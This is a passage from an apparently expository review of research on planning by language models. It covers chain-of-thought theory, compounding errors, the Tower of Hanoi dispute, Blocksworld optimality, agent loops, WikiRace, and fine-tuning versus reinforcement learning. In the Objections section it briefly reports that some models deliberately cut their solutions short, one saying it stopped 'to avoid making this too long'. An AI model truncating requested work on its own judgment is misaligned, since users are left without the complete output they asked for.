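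*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that writing out intermediate steps extends the range of problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and most theorists believe that the cup problem isn't one of them. If it can first write a number of steps polynomial in the length of its input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text serves as working memory. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, which makes each step trivial.

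Even the larger class probably excludes planning in general, since theorists believe PSPACE contains problems with no polynomial-time solution. The theorem also concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may never find. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, describe proofs that language models can in principle carry out any computation. One of these proofs covers models with random, untrained weights, so it gives no basis for predicting which models will plan well.

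Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers from scratch and ran each one in a loop. An external memory stored the record of the work, and the model received only the next instruction it needed. The models solved over 99% of problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting pancakes by flipping part of the stack. One version solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks. These results are good evidence that a transformer can learn to execute a planning procedure. They don't show that it can discover one, because the researchers chose the algorithm for each puzzle and trained the models on its steps.

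Training can also fail on a problem that looks easy. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan used a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the central node and the last node of one arm, and must write the path between those two nodes. Only the first step requires foresight, because the model must find which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has only one onward connection.

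In ordinary training, the model sees the correct path so far and predicts the next node. From the second node on, it can do this by looking up the onward connection, and it learns to do that. Because the lookup works for nearly all the training examples, there is little pressure to learn the first step, which requires searching backward from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models ended up choosing the first step at random, so with five arms they would find the right path about 20% of the time. The problem became easy when the models wrote the path from the goal back to the centre, because every step was then a lookup. A reasoning model can also work backward in its trace before it answers, so the failure is a concern for models that have to commit to the first step immediately.

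### One error in a thousand

The best-known argument that language models will fail at long plans is that their errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the plan, then a plan of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. A 1,000-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, but only about four times in 100,000 at 99%. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a version of this argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

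Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task if its accuracy on each step is 99%. The length rises to 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. The formula therefore also gives a reason to expect long plans to become feasible quite suddenly.

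It assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of error and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

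Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without written reasoning, still fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would not have fallen that far until turn 69, so its risk of error was clearly rising as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers gave models fabricated records of their earlier answers and varied the share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less often the models got turn 100 right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but they also got worse when it had some. The standard argument is too optimistic for these models because one mistake makes the next more likely.

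The reasoning versions of Qwen3, by contrast, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all correct or all wrong. Their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain this. Reinforcement learning may also have made the models less likely to continue a bad pattern.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's figure implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The benefit of written reasoning is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, but the theorem doesn't imply that benefit for this task, because a shallow circuit can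 add many numbers in parallel.

Futuhi and Sturtevant prove a bound for models that can correct their mistakes. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and recovers from a wrong state with probability at most c, then in the long run it is in a wrong state at least ε/(c + ε) of the time. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.5, that minimum is only about 0.2%, whereas the chance of a run with no mistakes shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Recovery helps most where mistakes are easy to undo, as when a driver misses a turn and can go back. But a validator rejects a finished plan that contains even one impossible action, so a model writing such a plan has to catch its errors beforehand.

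Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, caught them by voting. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, over a million moves, without a single error. Each call to the model covers one move. The system shows it the current state, asks for the move and the resulting state, and repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards responses with warning signs such as a broken format. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

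1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes at each step would complete the whole 20-disk solution about 34% of the time, and a lead of four about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero. Fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough for this. But the designers defined the steps in advance, which is much of the work in most real tasks, and voting makes results worse wherever the most common answer is wrong. The experiment still shows that compounding errors do not set a fixed limit on what a system built from language models can execute.

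### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* to have found a more basic limit. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even if it was longer than necessary.

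All the models solved small puzzles and failed almost completely beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. Each model wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, even though it had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this especially striking because following a procedure should be much easier than devising one.

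Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. It failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. In that puzzle, three pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large crossings in their training text.

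The positions of the errors don't fit a constant risk per move. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that averaged one error every 45 moves would fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about half the time, yet Claude almost never failed it. Each move became less reliable as the puzzle grew. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

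#### Objections

Lawsen's reply, which he says the language model Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that Apple tested how much text a model would output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, so models could not answer larger puzzles in full. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

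This objection holds for the largest puzzles, but it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models fail well before the limit and attributes this to a decision to stop early. However, Shojaee and colleagues recorded illegal moves about a sixth of the way through the eight-disk solution, which stopping early doesn't explain. In a revised version of their paper, they dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before.

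Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The recursive program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have memorised it. The test confirms that they could produce the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand for 255 moves, where the models in Apple's study failed.

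His objection to the river crossing is much stronger. Apple used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so the original paper marked models wrong on problems that had no solution. The revised version keeps only the crossings with fewer than six pairs and argues that the finding stands, because the accuracy of most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs.

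#### Retests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output limits from affecting the Tower of Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue had trouble from four disks on, usually because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. So output limits don't fully explain the failures, at least for this model. But the step-by-step version is harder in one way, because at each request Gemini had to work out from the disks alone where it was in the solution. A model reciting the moves from the start doesn't need to do that.

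The river crossing gave the opposite result. The puzzle is always solvable if the boat holds at least four people, but a boat for two can take at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five. On solvable crossings, Gemini succeeded reliably with as many as 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with boats for two, although most of the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs.

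The 100-pair crossing is easier than its size suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 trips. The hardest crossings for Gemini were four and five pairs with a boat for three, because very few sequences of trips work. Similarly, models in the planning competitions did best on problems that repeat one simple routine.

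Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that accuracy would fall gradually if the models were using a real algorithm, so the sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching.

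On the Tower of Hanoi, a model's success rate should drop steeply as disks are added, even if the model applies the correct algorithm and rarely makes a mistake. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. With a constant 99.9% accuracy per move, the model would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for these figures.

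Sinha and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Apple's results. The models follow the right plan for dozens of moves before they slip, so they seem to have the right plan but fail to carry it out. This is a better reading than the one in Apple's title, but it doesn't explain the failures on the river crossing with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, too few for slips to accumulate. The limit of a few hundred steps also didn't last. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

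### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

A valid plan can be longer than necessary, and Corrêa and colleagues thought that symbolic planners kept a decisive advantage when a plan had to be as short as possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2026, claims nearly the opposite for Blocksworld. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro's plans stay at the theoretical minimum length on problems where the planners fail.

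The problems are built on the path-star graph, with the table as the centre and each tower of blocks as an arm. The PDDL description lists the facts in random order, so a solver has to piece the towers together from statements about which block is on which. It then has to find the tower containing each target block, remove whatever is on top, and stack the targets in the required order.

Removing a covering block takes two actions, lifting it and putting it on the table. Moving a target into place also takes two. The bottom target stays where it is. If each tower contains at most one target, the cheapest plan therefore costs

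C = sum of 2 · depth + 2 · (number of targets − 1)

where a target's depth is the number of blocks on top of it. Suppose three targets have two, one and no blocks on top of them. Clearing them takes 2 · (2 + 1 + 0) = 6 actions and stacking the second and third takes 2 · 2 = 4, for a total of 10.

Bohnet and colleagues compared Gemini with LAMA, the planner from the previous section, on four sets of problems. The first set increases the number of targets, from 4 to 207 in the problems listed. The second has a single target in one of 12 towers, which grow to nearly 1,000 blocks. The third increases everything together, and the fourth puts two interleaved targets in each tower. The counts below come from the paper's appendix.

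| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, shortest possible | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Everything larger | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Interleaved targets | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

The paper reports "near-perfect precision" in tracking the minimum cost, but also that Gemini solved only 21% of the many-target problems optimally (9 of 43). Both statements come from the same results, but the precision claim covers only problems where Gemini found a valid plan, while the 21% counts every problem in the set. Across the first three sets, Gemini found valid plans for 43 of 124 problems. Of those plans, 38 were as short as possible, which is 88% of the valid plans but only 31% of all the problems.

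Some of the paper's claims contradict its appendix. According to the text, Gemini's successful plans for many-target problems are all strictly minimal, but 5 of the 14 are longer, including one that takes 456 actions when 268 would be enough. The text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both the many-target and the interleaved problems, whereas the appendix gives 33% and 36%. The action counts listed for the high towers are all odd, which the formula can't produce. They would make sense if the plan ended with the target in the hand, which would take one extra action.

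A larger problem with the comparison is that the planners had a time limit and Gemini didn't. LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, it solved 28 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks. Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning per action, or some 36,000 tokens for its longest optimal plan with many targets, which has 766 actions. Generating that many would take six minutes at 100 tokens a second. Bohnet and colleagues also ran A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, and it solved at most one of the 174 problems within 60 seconds. A fair test would give both sides the same time or the same amount of computation. LAMA might still lose on the largest problems, but these results can't show whether it would.

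The problems also leave out the interference between towers that makes optimal Blocksworld NP-hard. With at most one target per tower, clearing one target never affects another, so a solver can treat each tower separately and add up the results. In the high-tower problems, the shortest plan is to take off everything above the target, and a solver would have to make an odd mistake to find a longer valid plan. A program written for this special case could produce all these plans almost instantly. LAMA and A* have to discover the shortcut by general search, whereas Gemini seems to have recognised it. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how well Gemini would plan when towers do interfere.

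On the interleaved problems, Gemini usually missed the minimum. Only 5 of its 18 valid plans were as short as possible, and the others were between 20% and 46% too long. The shortest method moves a target straight onto the goal tower while clearing the way to the target below it, without first putting it on the table. With eight and ten towers, LAMA found the minimum and Gemini did not, although the paper says that LAMA's plans were consistently less efficient. From 12 to 20 towers, Gemini's plans were much shorter than LAMA's, with 302 actions against 614 at 20 towers. Gemini also solved eight interleaved problems larger than any that LAMA could solve within its 60-second limit.

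To check whether Gemini relied on familiar ideas about stacking blocks, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as abstract rules for attaching and detaching nodes in a graph. The number of valid plans hardly changed, at 13 for many targets and 14 for both high towers and the third set. Gemini also used a steady 47 tokens per action, which suggests that it works through the towers one block at a time, much as one would expect from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem for a long chain of dependent steps.

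Some of Gemini's failures also look like slips. Ten of its invalid plans for high towers have the minimum number of actions, and the longest has 1,273. A plan that is the right length but fails validation probably contains a wrong block name or two actions in the wrong order. Other failures are different. For example, one problem with 207 targets needs 1,614 actions, but Gemini's plan had only 16.

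## Experiments on prompts, training and agent design

How well a language agent plans depends on its model, how that model was trained, the wording of the prompt and the loop that the harness runs. Most of the tests described so far gave each model one prompt and one attempt, so they can't separate these influences. Other experiments have varied them one at a time, mostly with small or older models.

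### Six prompts and three loops on the same tasks

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Oriol Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite on 50 tasks, for a total of 1,800 episodes. They excluded reasoning models, whose training already provides part of what the prompts add.

Every task has a PDDL description, but the models receive only a plain-English account of the objects, the rules and the goal. A program checks each plan or action against the PDDL. Three of the five domains are standard (Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics). The other two are new, one about assigning traffic to computer servers and the other about placing hospital patients in beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones.

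In two thirds of the episodes, the model had to write a complete plan in advance or declare the task unsolvable. The simplest of the six prompts contained only this instruction. With chain of thought, the model was to reason freely first, with Plan-and-Solve to sketch subgoals first, and with Step-Back to list the relevant rules first. Self-Refine added rounds of self-criticism, and Tree of Thoughts added a search over partial plans.

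In the remaining episodes, the model acted one step at a time, using tools to inspect the task or carry out an action. ReAct is the basic loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from badly formed commands. Critic calls the same model a second time to approve or reject each action before it is carried out. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved.

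| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning ahead* | | | | | |
| Direct request | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 1,500 |
| Chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 7,100 |
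| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 32,300 |
| *Acting* | | | | | |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 25,600 |
| Reflexion | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 28,700 |
| Critic | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 45,100 |

Success rates varied most with the choice of model. Averaged over the six prompts, they ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 61% for the strongest. Averaged over the models, they ranged from 28% to 48% across prompts and from 19% to 23% across loops.

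Chain of thought raised the scores of three models by 15 to 20 points. No difference between prompts was statistically significant, because with 40 tasks and one run per combination, a difference had to reach 25 points after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is too small to show that prompts make no difference, and the similar gains in three models suggest that chain of thought helped.

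Every model did worse when acting than when planning ahead. GPT-4o fell from 78% with chain of thought to 40% with ReAct. The tasks themselves can't explain the drop, because an agent can write a full plan first and then carry it out. It can get everything in the written description with four tool calls: an overview with the goal, the objects, the possible actions and the current state. Actions are deterministic, so a plan that passes the check also works in the simulator. The agent may make 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. Every successful plan from the planning-ahead episodes fits within this limit.

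Under the study's rules, a single impossible action, such as picking up a ball with a gripper that already holds one, ends the episode. Such actions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks, whichever loop the agent used. The agents' instructions advised them to check the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7% of their actions. Infrequent checking can't be the whole explanation, because a model that plans ahead never gets to check the state and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan, but they didn't test this with a loop that requires a full plan first.

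Ending the episode at the first mistake makes sense where a wrong action does real damage, but it removes one of the main benefits of acting, finding out what went wrong. For example, o1-preview did far better on large Blocksworld problems once a checker reported its errors. If the simulator let agents continue after a mistake, they might match or even overtake models that plan ahead.

The models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 episodes (9%). When they planned ahead, more than half of their correct verdicts concerned a single Gripper task, in which the robot can never pick anything up. They claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks.

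These success rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved about ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. Reflexion and Critic might also work better with a model that reasons at length. But the argument that acting need not be harder than planning ahead applies to any model, so repeating the comparison would show whether newer agents still do worse when they act than when they plan ahead.

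### Search and self-criticism without a checker

Tree of Thoughts resembles a symbolic planner's search, but uses the model's own scores instead of a heuristic. In this study's version, the model proposed three continuations for each partial plan, each one to three actions long. In a separate call, it scored them from 0 to 10, and the search kept the two best. After six rounds, the model completed the better of the two remaining plans.

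The method used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models. One likely reason is that the search never returns to a partial plan it has dropped, so a bad early score can eliminate the only good route. Six rounds of search also cover at most 18 actions, while five of the Logistics tasks need between 39 and 63, so the model wrote most of the plan for those tasks in the final call, without any search.

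Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as a direct request and never raised success by more than five points. The experiment was a weak test of self-criticism, because the researchers allowed the critique to mention only wrong names, wrong arguments and formatting errors. They set this limit because earlier work had found models unreliable at judging their own plans.

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 criticise and revise its own plans over five rounds. On an 8×8 grid divided into two rooms, this method found a legal route to the goal 44% of the time, compared with 41% for a single ReAct-style prompt, 45% for a majority vote among five answers, and 12% for Tree of Thoughts. In Sokoban with one box, none of these methods solved more than 1% of the problems.

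Kumar and Cohen had more success by adding facts to the prompt. They ran the model on training problems, used a symbolic program to find its first illegal move, and added a short correction, for example that the only legal moves from cell (3,4) are north and south. After 60 training problems, success on the grid rose from 33% to 89%. It rose from 48% to 66% in Blocksworld and from 13% to 20% in Sokoban. On the grid, about 2,000 characters of these corrections worked much better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, which gave a success rate of 9%.

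The model already had a drawing of the grid but evidently wasn't using it well. Stronger models also improved, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 10% to 76% in a 10×10 maze. But the corrections helped models avoid illegal moves more than they helped them plan ahead. In Sokoban, 46% of DeepSeek V3's plans contained only legal moves, yet fewer than half of those reached the goal.

### Single steps and reachability

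Huang and colleagues also found that models' ability to judge whether a single step is legal improved with model size and longer reasoning, but their ability to judge what is reachable hardly improved. They tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families.

Scores on questions about reachable states can rise even when an ability stays flat. These questions also draw on the first ability, so a model that gets better at single steps still scores higher on them. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning at length, answered 57% of them correctly, compared with an overall average of 29%.

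Huang and colleagues then tested whether the models contain correct information that is missing from their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the network's internal numerical values, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. Across the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

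The probe did best, at 88%, on questions about what state follows from an action. The network often contains the right answer to these questions, and a better prompt or more training might bring it out. The probe reached only about 58% on questions about which facts must be true at some point in every plan and which actions could ever become possible. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models may largely lack this ability, which would explain why better prompts and file-keeping helped so little. However, the comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on examples with known answers and may have picked up patterns that the model itself does not use.

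They also gave Qwen3.5-27B the missing information directly, as a complete and verified list of what could be reached, and its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. The division into two abilities doesn't fit every result, though. On questions about facts that every plan must pass through, the verified information made little difference (54% without it, 52% with it), while a general memory of lessons from earlier mistakes raised accuracy to 65%.

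The format of the question also affects scores. The models got about 63% of yes-or-no questions about reachable actions right but only 3% of open ones. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right if the answers were evenly split, so a benchmark that supplies possible answers can make a model look much better at planning than it is.

### Getting lost on Wikipedia

Frontier models have also had trouble finding out what is reachable without a formal description of the environment. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, the target and the pages visited so far. It has 30 steps and no map, so it must use general knowledge to guess where an unseen page might lead.

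Gemini 3.1 solved 96% of the easy games (where the shortest route is three or four links), 70% of the medium games (five or six links) and 29% of the hard games (seven or eight links). GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 each solved more than 90% of the easy games but only 15% to 17% of the hard ones.

The models usually began sensibly by heading for a broad page with many links, such as the page on France, and often sketched a route from there, but they struggled when the route failed. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page on Rojhuwas, a village in India. By the eighth step it had reached the page for the right district, but it spent most of its remaining moves going back and forth between that page and the page for the local subdistrict. Each time, it reasoned that the other page probably listed the village. In nearly all the repetitive games that Ziomek and colleagues read, the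 model acknowledged in its reasoning trace that it was going in circles. The first ReAct agents, in 2022, also tended to repeat themselves.

Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games and won only 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of the hard games, and the paper gives the share of those it still won as 1% in one place and 12% in another. Only the 12% figure is consistent with the model's overall success rate of 18%.

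These figures probably overstate how much repetition hurts performance. A lost game always lasts the full 30 steps, so it has more chances to include a repeat than a game won in ten, and going back from a dead end can be the right move. The harness may also encourage loops, because it gives the model the titles of the pages already visited but not its earlier reasoning or the links it has seen. A model that returns to a page therefore has to start its reasoning again. An agent that kept notes might do better.

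The low scores on hard games also reflect gaps in knowledge. A page seven links away is often obscure, and even a good planner can't work towards a page if it knows nothing about the pages around it. To account for this, Ziomek and colleagues tested how well each model could tell whether one page links to another. Among ordinary chat models, this knowledge predicted success fairly well. Reasoning models with similar knowledge had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher. This is some of the better evidence that reasoning training improves planning itself, although the models also differ in other ways.

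There is no human score for the hard games. On public daily puzzles, people reached the target 98.5% of the time, while Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 always reached it and took at least one fewer step on average. Those puzzles are easier than the benchmark's easy games, so we can't tell from them whether people would score above 29% on the hard ones. This is the negative result here that applies most directly to frontier models, though the newest models in the study date from early 2026.

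### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a task. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight planning domains. The plans were 3 to 16 actions long.

On new problems of the same length, 99% of the model's plans were valid. This fell to 35% on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions, and to under 14% in Blocksworld. The model solved no problems in two domains that were missing from its training, or in two familiar domains when the researchers disguised the names. It had apparently learned what plans of a certain length look like in certain domains, but little that carried over to others.

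The researchers then added different kinds of reasoning to the training examples. In one version, the model wrote down the preconditions and effects of each action, and the training problems listed their rules in shuffled order. In the two new domains, the share of plans made up entirely of possible actions rose from 20% to 100%, but none of the plans reached its goal. In another version, the model learned from plans that contained deliberate mistakes, each followed by a marker for "wrong". It then flagged at least 97% of wrong steps in a separate test, but it produced no more valid plans than before. Gemini 3 had the same difficulty on Wikipedia, where it detected that it was stuck but didn't find a way out.

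Reinforcement learning helped more. A valid plan received a reward of 1, and an invalid plan received partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a correct plan. For example, if the correct plan was ABCDEFG and the model wrote ABBCEFG, the longest shared run was EFG and the reward was 3/7. Without partial credit, a model that rarely writes a valid plan would rarely get any reward to learn from.

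Huang and colleagues trained on a tenth of the longer problems and tested on the rest. The share of valid plans rose from 34.8% to 41.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems reached 37.7%, so the extra data alone may account for nearly half of the gain. More interestingly, the model solved 12.5% of the problems in the two new domains, up from zero. In the version published at a planning conference, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2025) also describe reinforcement learning as a promising direction.

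Ziomek and colleagues report a similar pattern in Wikipedia navigation games. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for choosing the link closest to the target, and its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games. It reached 4.6% on medium games and stayed at zero on hard ones. However, the chat version of the same model won 49% of easy games and 4% of medium ones without this training, so the gain over an ordinary chat model is much smaller. The paper also states that the training pairs overlap with the test pairs, which may be a misprint for the opposite.

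Both experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and brief training. They show that a little reinforcement learning doesn't turn a small model into a good planner, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the far longer training behind DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.

#### Why reinforcement learning might generalise better

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each arrangement of the blocks is a node, and each legal move connects two nodes. They assume that the model chooses its next node only from the target i and the current node j. Fine-tuning then pushes the probability of moving to node k towards

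P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / (sum of N(i, j, k′) over all nodes k′)

where N(i, j, k) is the number of times the training plans for target i go from j to k. Suppose ten training plans bound for London pass through Paris, and nine continue by way of Calais and one by way of Dieppe. The model will choose Calais 90% of the time. If no plan bound for London passes through Lyon, the formula puts no constraint on what the model does there. It may have seen the road from Lyon to Paris in plans for other destinations, but fine-tuning gives it no reason to combine the two facts.

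The theory covers policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-AI's training method. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, policy gradient has the same loss function as fine-tuning on the correct paths that the model has just produced. A model that never finds a correct path therefore learns nothing. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from exploration, because the model sometimes finds a correct path that was missing from the original examples and then trains on it.

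The drawback is that the model gradually settles on a single solution. Suppose the routes through Calais and Dieppe are equally good and the model uses each half the time. In a small batch it may choose Calais more often by chance, so Calais gets more of the reward and becomes more likely in the next batch. Training doesn't correct this imbalance, which tends to grow. In the experiments, the model kept losing variety after it had reached perfect accuracy on the training problems, until it gave only one path for each start and target. As variety ran out, further training also lowered its accuracy on new problems.

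A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength λ, training settles where each option that survives has a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(p / λ)

where p is the chance that the option leads to a valid path. Suppose the model originally chose Calais 60% of the time, Dieppe 10% and a dead end 30%. If λ is 0.5, the result is about 81%, 13.5% and 5.5%. Calais and Dieppe keep their ratio of six to one, so the variety survives, but the model still chooses the dead end about once in 18 attempts. A weaker penalty would nearly eliminate that mistake and do less to stop the drift towards one route.

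Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate the value of each possible step. They gave a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each impossible move. In theory, all correct next steps end up with the same value, so the model shouldn't favour one correct route over another. In the experiments, the model kept producing varied routes and did significantly better on new problems than one trained with policy gradient. But Q-learning failed almost entirely when the only reward was for a correct complete path.

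The experiments used a single-layer transformer, mainly on random graphs with 100 nodes, so they illustrate the theory without showing how strong these effects are in a frontier model. The drift after perfect accuracy should stop under DeepSeek-AI's algorithm, because a model learns nothing from a question when all its responses are correct. Variety could still shrink before that point, and Wang and colleagues cite a report of such a loss in reasoning models. Their Q-learning remedy also needs a program that recognises every impossible move. Such a program takes a few lines of code for Blocksworld, but nobody has one for a task like organising a conference.

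## Tournaments in chess, poker and Werewolf

A planning problem stays the same while a model works on it, and a validator can check whether the answer is correct. In a game, an opponent replies to every move, so the model has to keep making decisions in positions it may not have expected.

A match therefore tests abilities that the PDDL problems leave out, such as guessing what the other side will do, acting on incomplete information and recovering from a bad position. A tournament also gets harder as better models join it, whereas a fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy. However, the result only compares the players who took part, so a weak player can win if the others are weaker.

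The largest set of such results for language models comes from Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind launched in 2025 with Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments in three games between models available in February 2026. Google's own models compete, which is a reason for caution, but Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that the harnesses and game environments are open-source, so outsiders can inspect them.

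### How the ratings work

Game Arena rates chess players with a version of Elo, the system that chess federations use for people. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected result:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

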